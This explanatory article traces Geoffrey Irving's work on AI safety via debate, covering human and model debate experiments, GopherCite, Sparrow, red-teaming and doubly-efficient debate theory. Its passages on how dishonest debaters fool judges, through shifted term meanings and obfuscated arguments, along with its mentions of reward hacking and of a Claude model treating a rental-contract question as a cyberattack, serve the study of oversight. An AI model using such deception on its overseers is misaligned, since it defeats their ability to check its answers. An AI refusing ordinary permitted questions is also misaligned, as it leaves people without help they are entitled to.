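# Geoffrey Irving and AI safety via debate, from OpenAI to DeepMind and after

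## What was Irving working on at OpenAI, and what is known about his leaving in 2019?

Geoffrey Irving is a computer scientist best known in AI safety for debate, a method of training AI in which two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge decides which wins. He and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed it in 2018. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly, usually with help from AI. Ordinary training on human feedback assumes that people can tell good answers from bad ones, an assumption that becomes less reliable as systems come to know more than the people rating them.

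Before working on AI safety, Irving earned a doctorate at Stanford, worked on computational physics and geometry at Pixar, Weta Digital and elsewhere, and co-led a theorem-proving project at Google Brain, according to *Geoffrey Irving*, a profile by the AI safety nonprofit LawZero. He left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019, moved to the UK government's AI Safety Institute in 2024 and co-founded the nonprofit Resolution in 2026.

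### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described the simplest version as a game in five steps. Both debaters see a question. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each to maximise its chance of winning. The debaters can be two copies of the same network, as in the programs that mastered Go. After training, the system can give its opening answer as the output without running the debate.

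The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, the opponent of a lying debater can expose the lie, and honesty becomes the winning strategy. Irving and his colleagues treated the claim as an empirical question to be tested in each setting.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the judge leans back. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks, and he wins because Alice has no answer. The debate ends without anyone listing the beaches, the cost or the February weather. A debater who changes course halfway ("Wait, no, Hawaii") loses, since the switch concedes the original answer. The full reason for the right answer is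 the whole tree of points and counterpoints, which may be far too large to read. But if two strong players chose one path through the tree, that path is evidence about all of it. Similarly, a novice watching two Go professionals can't understand the moves but can count the score.

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, gives this picture a mathematical form. Replace the human judge with H, any procedure that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem. This is the usual meaning of "feasible". If H has to answer questions alone, it can handle the class P. If an AI system proposes a solution x and H merely checks it, the reach extends to NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Now let Bob reply to x with an objection y. Alice deserves to win if there is some x such that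 H accepts it whatever y Bob chooses. Every further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the front of the formula:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question q, formulas of this kind cover exactly PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. They cover nothing outside PSPACE because a machine with that much memory can work through every possible debate one branch at a time, reusing the same space. They cover all of it because any long computation with a small memory can be turned into a short argument about where it went wrong.

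For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2ⁿ and how many of them fall in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob names that half. Alice splits it again, Bob names a quarter, and so on until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob has no winning reply. For n = 100 there are about 10³⁰ numbers to check, but the debate takes only around a hundred rounds, and the judge only has to do addition and one primality test.

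The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues offered it only as an analogy. Irving (2019) pointed out in *Safety at OpenAI*, the slides for a talk on 24 April that year, that stronger theorems were available, since one prover is enough for PSPACE and two can reach a larger class, NEXP. But those proofs translate the problem into algebra over finite fields, and a network that plays well only on reasonable Go boards would play badly on the translated ones. He preferred results in which the debaters just play the game.

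The paper's one machine-learning experiment used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise a digit from six nonzero pixels picked at random, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Two debaters who could see the whole image each named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. They could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them. The judge then decided which of the two named digits fitted better. The honest debater won on 88.9% of images, where a win meant it could beat all nine possible lies. With four pixels instead of six, the judge was right 48.2% of the time on random pixels, and the honest debater won on 85.2% of images.

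Much of the gain came from making the liar commit to one false digit at the start. When the liar didn't have to commit and could win through any mistake by the judge, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The result is encouraging about weak judges, but only within narrow limits. The debaters could reveal only true pixels, the judge was a machine with no prejudices about digits, and a search algorithm played both debaters. Some of the improvement may also have come from better-chosen pixels, since the baseline judge saw random ones. Irving and colleagues had only a prototype website for human judges, on which debaters argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog and could reveal one pixel each. They played it informally and found lying extremely difficult.

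### The Reflection team and its call for social scientists

Irving recalls in *Why I joined AISI* that he led OpenAI's Reflection team. His April 2019 slides divide OpenAI into capability, safety, and policy, with four subteams under safety. Clarity tried to interpret what goes on inside neural networks. Robustness studied what can still go wrong when the training objective is right, such as accidents during training. Foresight studied how networks improve with scale. Reflection tried to learn what people want by asking them questions, and to get answers they would endorse after thinking them over.

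The standard way of doing this was to collect human ratings, train a model to predict them, and then train agents against the predictions. Irving expected this might fail somewhere past human level, where an answer's predicted value and its real value could diverge. He proposed having AI systems help with the supervision. Debate was one candidate method. Another was Christiano's amplification, in which a person judges an answer with the help of an AI system's answers to smaller subquestions. A third was DeepMind's recursive reward modelling.

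All of these depend on human judgement, and in 2018 no dialogue system could hold a debate worth judging. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed having people play both the debaters and the judge, so that the human half of the scheme could be tested years before the AI half was ready. They argued that debate acts as an amplifier. A judge who gives up biases once they are exposed could reach conclusions well beyond their unaided ability, while a judge who enjoys having those biases confirmed would reward debaters for feeding them. Finding out which kind of judge people are takes experiments that psychologists and other social scientists know how to design, and most AI safety researchers had no such training. Irving and Askell's announcement of the paper advertised full-time posts for social scientists at OpenAI.

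### Four problems in April 2019

The slides are a useful record of what Irving thought unsolved a year after the paper.

Irving's first question was whether people are good enough judges. He guessed that debate might align systems much stronger than the judge if the judge's reasoning ability and morality are above some threshold, but that it would otherwise fail or end in disaster. Humans seemed to him to be close to that threshold, which he found a suspicious coincidence. His tentative explanation was that life evolved slowly for about four billion years before humans took over the world in some 70,000, perhaps because they had just crossed a similar threshold in reasoning. If so, the safety margin is thin. He had tried to model the threshold mathematically but was not satisfied with any of his models. He suggested an experiment on a subject where the truth is known, paying more for successful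 lies than for successful honesty and measuring how much more it takes before honesty loses.

He was also worried about counterarguments that exist but are hard to find. For example, Alice says there are no black swans, or else Bob would have found one. Bob says he can't find one but they might exist. Under the rules of the 2018 game Alice wins, which is absurd for some questions. The strength of Bob's failure as evidence depends on how well he searches, and the judge may have no way of knowing that. Making the debaters equally strong doesn't help when neither can find the swan. Irving considered several partial remedies. One was to train a system to predict after n steps of search what it would find after 2n, but he thought this would work only at the margin, and his next slide read "Something else?"

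A third gap was that the judge could not inspect a debater's internal reasoning. Training can give each debater access to the other's internal activity, so Bob may be able to tell that Alice is giving an answer for a malicious reason, but he cannot show the judge what he has seen. Irving wanted Bob to be able to point to the malicious thought itself. That would require combining debate with interpretability, the study of what a network's internal activity means, and he said the details were unclear.

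The remaining problem was how to handle statistical questions. Arguing about the average height of the world's seven billion people by splitting them into ever smaller groups takes about 33 rounds, though a small survey would answer the question well. Irving sketched a fix that used random sampling. If Alice says the average is 1.6 metres, the game picks a random person and gives her a penalty equal to the square of her error, so a person 1.5 metres tall would mean a penalty of 0.01. She minimizes her expected penalty by stating the true mean. Irving could not see how to extend this to a claim like "it's going to rain, because it feels like it does before rain", which rests on a mass of past experience. Ordinary deep learning makes such judgements all the time, and a safety method that couldn't handle them would struggle to compete.

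### Debates between people

Irving said in episode 16 of AXRP (2022), a podcast on AI safety research, that he hired Beth Barnes to run the human experiments. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the group's work in the second half of 2019. They began with free-text debates and planned to show the transcripts to online crowdworkers, then switched to stronger judges who could question the debaters. The debates remained unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on each. The group settled on a target of judges picking the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

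The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics and mislead most people. One question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when an ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater argued honestly for the right answer and the other argued for a worse one. When the liar won, the researchers tried to identify the trick that had worked, changed the rules to defeat it, and ran more debates.

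In early debates, dishonest debaters evaded scrutiny by ignoring questions, pretending to misunderstand them, or steering attention away from the weak part of their case. Barnes and colleagues responded with a structured format in which debaters make a few explicit claims and object to each other's. The next round then focuses on a single disputed claim. The last round, which covers a very narrow claim, decides the debate.

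Adding structure to the debates exposed a subtler way for the liar to evade challenges, which was to shift the meaning of a term. In one debate the liar argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over. The liar could take "the iceberg" to include the air when challenged on the spill, and to mean only the ice when challenged on the displacement. Each half of the argument is defensible under one reading, but no single reading supports both. The honest debater often couldn't explain this within the 250-character limit.

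The fix was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made an earlier statement. The copy can't see what the opponent said later. Asked what "the iceberg" meant, it has to choose a meaning without knowing which half of the argument is under attack. If different copies give the same meaning, the honest debater attacks the half that this meaning makes false. If they give different meanings, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. People can't be copied, so one version of the rules used teams of two, and the partner who had not seen the later rounds answered the same question. Barnes and colleagues found the mechanism promising in several practical examples, and in theory it extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

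The work then stalled on what Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, called the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument has a false conclusion and many steps, and neither debater can locate the flaw. Their simplest example asks whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number set as a factoring challenge, breaks down into smaller prime factors. The honest debater says yes, because a primality test shows that it does, and supplies a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says no, picks a suitable number X, and makes two claims, that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above X.

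At least one of those claims is false, and the honest debater knows it. But a debater who could always name the false one could factor RSA-2048 by repeatedly halving the range. So the honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and the liar can say the same about the proof of the primality test. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

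Barnes and Christiano didn't think this case would fool anyone for long, because the honest side could explain that factoring is hard and checking the test is easy. The physics debates were a bigger problem, because for every physics question they studied, they could build a dishonest argument that they saw no way to distinguish from an honest one. The liar picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. Honest arguments were not noticeably shorter. Two that they began to write down had around 30 nodes each with less than half the tree filled in, and a judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single point to side with the honest debater.

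This was the black-swan problem from the slides, except that a liar could create the situation on purpose. Barnes and Christiano credited Irving and others with raising the general difficulty years earlier. They concluded that if the honest debater has only feasible computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the same computing power could verify. This limit rules out much of what the PSPACE theorem had suggested debate could do. Later theory, including doubly-efficient debate, starts from this limit. In 2026 Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with an interview podcast, that there was still no good solution.

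### The move to DeepMind

Irving left for DeepMind during these experiments or soon after, probably in the second half of 2019. He was still presenting for OpenAI on 24 April, and Barnes and colleagues name him among the main researchers on the work done in the third and fourth quarters. The exact month he left and his first title at DeepMind are unclear. His early work there was on language models, and by July 2022 he led its Scalable Alignment team.

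Irving is not known to have said publicly why he left OpenAI. The reasons he gave in TIME's *Geoffrey Irving* (2024) concern his later move from industry into government. A non-disparagement agreement doesn't seem to explain his silence. According to a note in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online list of former staff who might be bound not to criticise the company, Irving reports never having signed one. His research agenda stayed the same at DeepMind. He told AXRP that he, Christiano and Amodei had turned to language at OpenAI because their safety methods involved talking problems through with people, and that he continued this work at DeepMind. He also continued the social science side of the programme, mentioning in an online comment from his DeepMind years that he was working with social scientists in governance, ethics and psychology.

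The move was separate from the departures that led to Anthropic, the AI company that Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Irving and Amodei did disagree while they were colleagues. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving recalled sketching out the argument with Amodei on blackboards in "2018 or 2019". He said Amodei believed that if you train a model on plenty of good behaviour and then scale it up, the good behaviour will generalise. Irving expected some kind of phase shift between human-level and superhuman systems, with no training data from beyond it and no assurance that the model would change in the right direction. This is one participant's memory from at least seven years later. Irving was answering the interviewer, Tom Reed, who had asked why AI companies are more optimistic about alignment than Irving is, and whether he and Amodei already disagreed about it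 in 2017. Irving did not give the disagreement as a reason for leaving.

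## How did the debate work continue at DeepMind?

Irving's early safety papers at DeepMind were about language models, and none contains a full debate. AXRP host Daniel Filan opened the July 2022 episode *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* by asking what had happened to debate. Irving answered that he was still building up towards it.

Irving's Scalable Alignment Team worked on both models that can argue in language and facts that a judge can check directly. Debate needs both. Every line of a debate has to end in a fact the judge can check, and few interesting questions can be settled using only facts that everybody knows. The team's wider plan was to help people judge AI systems, make a system's explanations match its real reasoning, and search for failures that don't appear in normal use. Debate was one candidate method for helping people judge AI systems.

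By the time of the interview, the team had tried parts of a long, multi-round debate system but had not built all of it. Irving had also come to think that keeping the judge silent, as in the 2018 game, was obviously wrong, because people need to ask what a debater means and say what they currently believe. He expected training to produce some of this interaction by itself, since a debater can improve its chances of winning by asking the judge's opinion halfway through and changing approach if the judge has misunderstood.

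Filan objected that a debater could use the same information to manipulate the judge. Irving replied that he wouldn't feel safe if his only protection from a strong, malicious debater was that it understood people badly. His answer makes safety depend entirely on honesty winning the debate game even against a debater who knows the judge well, and nobody had shown that it does.

### GopherCite

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) tried to make more facts checkable. They trained GopherCite, a version of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher, to back each answer with a quotation. GopherCite sends the user's question to Google Search, reads the resulting pages, and writes a short answer followed by a passage from one of them. While GopherCite is quoting, the software restricts it to text that appears word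 for word in the source, so it can't invent a quotation.

Human raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to support it. The researchers used about 33,000 rated pairs of answers to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer people will prefer. They then used its scores to train GopherCite further and to pick the best of many drafts.

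Raters found GopherCite's answers plausible and supported 80% of the time on 115 factual questions, and 67% of the time on 121 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Answers and evidence chosen by people scored 83.5% on the factual questions. When GopherCite declined to answer the roughly one-third of questions where its answers had the lowest reward scores, its results rose to about 90% on the factual questions and 80% on the Reddit questions.

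These numbers measure whether answers were supported, not whether they were true. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat common falsehoods, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported but only 22.2% truthful and informative. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan as support.

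Menick and colleagues suggested countering misleading quotations with debate, in which a second model quotes evidence for the other side. Debate could also help with negative claims. No single passage proves that no US president was ever an AI researcher, but the claim could stand if an opponent searched for a counterexample and found none. The black-swan problem applies here too, however. Statistical claims, which were also on Irving's 2019 list of problems, would still need something stronger.

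Irving told AXRP that another reason for GopherCite was that people could ask it about anything, so researchers would face more realistic safety problems. His earlier work had used summarisation because a summary seemed to depend only on the article, but a good summary might explain jargon or convert a currency, which takes outside knowledge. Chatbots now routinely link to web pages in their answers, usually without an opposing model to challenge the sources.

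### Finding failures and measuring uncertainty

Another 2022 paper, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, by Ethan Perez and colleagues including Irving, used one model to search for another's failures. As Irving described it on AXRP, an attacking model writes very many questions, a target model answers them, and a classifier flags the answers that look bad. The classifier can raise a fair number of false alarms, because people check what it flags, but it mustn't miss much. The method found many failures, and the researchers could direct it at a particular kind, such as leaks of private information.

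Irving saw this as a primitive version of the self-play in debate. Only the attacker learned, while the target stayed fixed. Automated attacks of this kind are now a normal part of testing models before release.

The work on uncertainty was less successful. Human ratings are expensive, so it would help to know which ones would improve a reward model most. That requires separating uncertainty that more information can reduce from uncertainty that it can't. Before a coin toss, the odds are even, and studying the coin further won't change them. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, the odds are still even, but there is an answer to learn. Ratings are worth collecting only when the uncertainty is of this reducible kind.

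Adam Gleave and Irving tried to estimate this second kind in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022). They trained several reward models and treated disagreement among them as a sign that there was something to learn. Choosing data this way did not significantly improve results. Even on artificial data, where the researchers knew the coin-toss part exactly, the estimates correlated only weakly with the model's errors. The reward models may have been too alike because they all started from the same language model, but Irving told AXRP that he didn't have a full explanation. Training many large models separately would have cost too much. He expected someone to solve the problem eventually, and wanted the estimates for deployed systems too, so that a model could decline to answer when its uncertainty was high. DeepMind's later debate experiments did not use these estimates.

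### Sparrow

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) moved from single answers to conversation in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They built their model, Sparrow, from Chinchilla, a smaller but stronger successor to Gopher. They broke down the aims of helpful, correct and harmless dialogue into 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice."

Raters chose the best of several replies, and in a separate task they were given a single rule and tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it. DeepMind used the data from each task to train separate reward models, and trained Sparrow against both. Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of the conversations where raters tried to make it do so. When it gave evidence for a factual answer, raters judged the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time.

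Rules of this kind are designed to catch faults in a single reply, so they miss tendencies that show up only across many. Training made some of these tendencies worse. On ambiguous questions about social groups, Sparrow's average bias towards stereotyped answers rose from 0.05 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is the maximum.

Glaese and colleagues chose dialogue partly to gain experience for later supervising AI systems through dialogue. They illustrated the need for this with their own disagreement over a transcript. A user looking for a boyfriend wanted someone "like you", and Sparrow replied that it was clearly not male. One researcher complained that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. Another pointed out that it hadn't, and the first agreed. Then someone else noticed that Sparrow had failed to make clear that it had no gender. The designers of the rules needed several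 turns to judge one short exchange, so a rater working alone would miss things. Capable models could supply such corrections, and in debate they do so as opponents. The researchers thought that people and models would also have to cooperate to clear up misunderstandings.

Sparrow remained a research model, but AI companies still use written rules. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that OpenAI trains its models on many such rules, while Anthropic has only a few hard rules and relies more on general explanation.

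In the same interview, Irving said that Sparrow was fairly good at avoiding racist statements, though most of its training was in answering factual questions. After the team also trained it on some poetry, it still avoided racism when answering questions but was "very happy" to write horrible racist poems. Irving gives this as one reason he distrusts the idea that good behaviour will carry over to new situations. When his interviewer suggested that a much more capable model wouldn't make this mistake, Irving allowed that generalisation may improve with capability, but he said that a current Claude model had just treated a question about his rental contract as a possible cyberattack. These anecdotes can't settle how a much stronger system would behave, but they do show that a team can measure good behaviour in one domain and be wrong to expect it in another.

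### Feedback on steps or on answers

A debate exposes the reasons for an answer, which is useful only if the reasons matter as well as the result. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) tested this on school maths problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They compared outcome feedback, on whether a model's final answer is right, with process feedback, on each step of its reasoning.

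The choice of training method made little difference to final answers. A model trained only on whether its answers were right got 23.5% of them wrong, compared with 22.3% for one trained to imitate solutions written by people. The reasoning differed much more. Among solutions with the right final answer, 19.8% of the first model's contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. For example, one solution reached the right number of face masks despite stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

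Adding a reward model narrowed the gap, even when the reward model was trained only on final answers. Its predictions agreed with human labels of individual steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels used to train it only 77% of the time. Recognising a good step seems to have been easier than working out the answer. In the best system, 3.4% of solutions with correct final answers contained reasoning errors. Uesato and colleagues warned that maths is a favourable case, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other domains, a model may get higher ratings by manipulating its users.

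Process feedback also requires people to understand the steps, so they would need help with work beyond their expertise. Uesato and colleagues named debate and amplification as ways to provide that help. Companies have since relied heavily on outcome feedback for tasks where a computer can check the result. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he believes companies have had models judge the work on vaguer tasks since o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, though he doesn't know for certain. He expects that method to break down eventually.

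### Weak models judging strong ones

DeepMind published its large test of debate itself in July 2024. Irving left that year and is not an author of the paper. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used language models as both debaters and judges, on nine sets of questions with two possible answers each.

In three of the sets, the debaters could read and quote an article that the judge couldn't see. Most earlier debates between language models had used a reading task like this. Hiding the article gives the judge an artificial handicap, whereas a superhuman system would also reason better and know more than its judge. In the other six sets, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Five of these covered subjects such as maths, logic and science, and one combined text with images.

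Two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge was one of four models, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time and the judge asks it questions. They also had the judge answer alone.

| Questions | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge alone |
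|---|---|---|
| Only the debaters see the article (3 sets) | Better | Better, except with Gemma 7B, which gained nothing |
| Everyone sees the same text (5 sets) | Better | Slightly better with GPT-3.5; no significant difference with Gemini Pro 1.0; worse with Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 |
| Text and images (1 set, Gemini Pro 1.5 as judge) | Better | No significant difference |

The wins over consultancy are weak evidence, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledged, because a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat. The judge working alone is a harder baseline. The most informative judges in the second row are GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, since they were weaker than the debaters but probably strong enough to follow them. Debate helped them little or not at all. Even in the first row, judges did better when they read the article themselves.

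Debate looked more useful when the stronger model could choose which answer to defend, as it would in training. Gemini chose correctly on 84% of the same-text questions and 88% of those with an article. With a lone consultant, the judge tended to agree whether the consultant was right or wrong. With an opponent present, the judge caught far more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones, so overall accuracy was no higher than with a consultant, and sometimes lower. For training, though, the judge most needs to notice when the stronger model is wrong, because otherwise training rewards the mistake.

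Judges were about as accurate after one round of debate as after three, although the theory of debate depends on opponents narrowing a dispute over many rounds. Irving said in 2026 that models still couldn't sustain adversarial reasoning for more than a couple of turns before their accuracy decayed. More persuasive debaters made judges only slightly more accurate.

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw. In six of the other 12, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater picked a convenient reading. This resembles the iceberg trick from the human debates, and the study did not use cross-examination. Irving had also wanted the judge to be able to speak during a debate, but the researchers left that out because an earlier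 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues had found no benefit.

The main limitation is that nobody trained the debaters to win. They were ordinary models following prompts, and earlier training had encouraged them to be honest, which may have handicapped the one assigned to lie. The judges probably had much more practice answering questions than judging arguments. The results are therefore weak evidence about how debate would work as a training method.

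### After 2024

Google DeepMind kept debate in its plans. Its April 2025 paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, includes debate among the ways AI systems could help people judge the output of other AI systems.

Experiments published in 2026 took up two of the steps that Kenton and colleagues had left for later, one of which was training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that a weak judge gives better training labels after seeing a critic's argument. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using debate during training on AI feedback reduced reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task well. Tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, where debate would be most valuable, remained for future work.

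The other step was to use human judges, as in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). If the result in its title holds widely, weak models are poor stand-ins for people, and the 2024 results may understate how much debate can help a human judge. The paper also describes preventing debaters from exploiting the judge as an open problem.

### The capabilities objection

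In 2022 Filan also raised the objection with Irving that research like this is close to ordinary work on making AI more capable, and so might make the problem worse. Irving mostly agreed that the worry was relevant. He told AXRP that methods that get powerful behaviour out of weak human feedback do improve capabilities, but that they also let people keep some understanding of what AI systems are doing, and why, as the systems become too advanced to check directly. He saw no way to avoid this kind of research, because getting models to explain themselves honestly would not be enough if the full explanation was too long for anyone to read. He accepted that the research risked bringing forward artificial general intelligence.

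The argument works only if the gain in oversight outweighs the gain in speed, and Irving offered no estimate of either. The team's results up to then partly supported the objection. GopherCite made a language model more useful straight away, and Sparrow and the maths work did the same within months, but the debate system these projects were meant to prepare for did not yet exist.

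## What does doubly-efficient debate prove, and how does it work?

While his team at DeepMind trained language models, Irving returned to the theory of debate with two colleagues, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras. The 2018 theorem had assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, so an honest debater might be able to win only by searching through every possible solution, which can take exponentially many steps. No real model could do this, and the theorem left open whether the honest debater would still win if both sides had realistic computing limits. The obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described suggested that it sometimes wouldn't.

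Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that for many tasks an honest debater can win using a feasible amount of computation, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. These are tasks that people could check themselves if they had time to go through every step. In the debate, the number of human judgements doesn't have to grow with the length of the task.

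### The definition

The theory starts with a yes-or-no question that takes T steps to answer. Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. Some steps are ordinary calculation, while others call for human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract is clear. Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. A debater's query to the oracle stands for a model predicting what people would say, while the judge's query stands for asking real people, so only the judge's queries take human time.

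A debate protocol sets three limits: how long the honest debater may compute, how long the judge may compute, and how many times the judge may consult the oracle. It must also meet two conditions, for some probabilities c above 1/2 and s below 1/2:

- **Completeness:** if the right answer is yes, an honest Alice gets the judge to accept with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** if the right answer is no, an honest Bob keeps the probability that the judge accepts at s or below, whatever Alice does.

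A debate protocol is doubly efficient if the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs very little time and very few queries. The dishonest debater has no time limit. This definition makes precise the 2018 hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

In training, two models would play this game against each other, and people would answer only the judge's queries. The theorem guarantees that an honest debater has a winning strategy that takes a feasible amount of computation, but not that training will find that strategy. After training, the debate still runs each time someone uses the system, but without people, and Alice's answer stands unless Bob points out a flaw. In the 2018 proposal, the trained system could give its opening answer without a debate.

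### Why there are two debaters

Complexity theorists already knew how a weak judge could check a powerful machine without an opponent. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem by replying to a series of random challenges. The PCP theorem shows how to write out a solution so that a judge can get evidence that it is correct by reading only three randomly chosen bits. If these results applied to human judgement, debate might be unnecessary.

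Classic interactive proofs need an exact mathematical description of the problem. The proof of IP = PSPACE turns logic into algebra. It replaces "x and y" with x × y, and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which give the right results when x and y are 0 or 1. The judge then tests the prover's claims at other values, such as x = 17. This works if every part of the formula is known. It fails if one part is "a person would find this clause clear", because a person can only judge real clauses, and no real clause has 17 as its first bit.

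A proof relativises if it still holds when everyone gets access to the same black box. IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem can both become false with such access. The proof that debate reaches PSPACE still holds, because the debaters play the same game and the judge can query the black box at the end.

Irving had already written on an April 2019 slide that "complexity analogies should relativize", but his concern then was how well the debaters would play. His June 2025 post *The need to relativise in debate* gave a different reason, that we can ask a human judge questions but can't turn the judge into a formula. The post proposed a rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs has to relativise to matter for AI safety, with possible exceptions where something more exact than a human does the checking.

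### Narrowing a dispute to one step

The simplest protocols assume that people always give the same answer to the same question. The first applies the halving method from the 2018 prime-counting example to a computation of limited length. If the computation takes a million steps, Alice writes down the complete contents of its memory at step 500,000, and Bob says which half contains an error. After about 20 halvings, only one step is left. The judge checks it, and asks for a human judgement if the step requires one.

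An honest Alice runs the computation once, and an honest Bob reruns parts of it, which together takes about T steps. Bob can always find the half with the error because he can redo every step himself, which isn't possible with an obfuscated argument.

Halving still leaves the judge with about 20 snapshots of the memory to read, and each could be very long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this with cross-examination, which came from the earlier human experiments. Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge reads only that step and the entries it depends on. Alice wins if the step is correct, and otherwise Bob wins. Alice has to commit to every step before she knows which one Bob will attack. With language models, the debaters and judge can question an independent copy of a debater by removing the earlier messages from its context.

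The paper's motivating example is a law or contract in which a misplaced comma could cost millions. Having experts read every draft a model produces in training would be far too expensive. With cross-examination, a rater would see only a few sentences, however long the contract was, and Bob would have to check the rest.

The same protocols work when Alice has to come up with the solution herself. She presents a plan and a justification for it, and the debate covers each step of checking them. Here the theorem limits only the work of arguing for the plan, not the work of finding a good one, which may take much longer.

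### When people disagree

Real people often disagree, so the paper's main theorem treats each human judgement as a random draw. In the conference version, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) describe this as picking a random person and asking for that person's opinion. Alice now has to predict how likely a "yes" is at each step. The protocol works as follows:

1. Alice states the probability that the step comes out as "yes", given the earlier steps it depends on.
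2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two and drops any whole number from the total. If either debater chose at random, the result is random too, so the other can't steer it.
3. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, the protocol records "yes" for the step. Otherwise it records "no".
4. Bob can accept the step or stop the debate. If he stops it, the judge collects many human judgements on that step, and Alice loses if her probability was too far off.
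5. If Bob never stops the debate, the last recorded step decides the answer.

The paper illustrates this with a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher plans to find the relevant studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks, and analyse the results statistically. Alice carries out the plan and quotes each study to justify her choices. She leaves one study out and predicts a 3/4 chance that a rater would see a clear flaw in it. Bob objects, so human raters judge whether that study has a clear flaw. Alice wins if the share who see one is close enough to 3/4.

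A dishonest Alice could shift every probability slightly, so that no single error is large enough to catch. Over a long task, these errors could change the final answer. The theorem therefore depends on a number K, the Lipschitz constant, which measures how sensitive the outcome is to such shifts. If every probability of a human "yes" moves by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must move by less than K × δ.

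The conference version compares two statistics from a survey of yes-or-no answers. A few errors barely affect the average, but a single error changes whether the number of yeses is odd. The contract example can also be sensitive to errors. If a rater must approve all 100 clauses of a contract, a 1% chance of a stray objection to each clause gives the contract a 63% chance of failing. Taking the majority view of several people on each clause would make the outcome much more stable, provided that most people agree about each clause.

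With these assumptions, the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5. Irving (2023) explained in the discussion *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* that this figure matters only because it exceeds 1/2. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result can raise the probability as high as desired, although reaching 99% from 3/5 takes more than a hundred repetitions.

### How large the constant is

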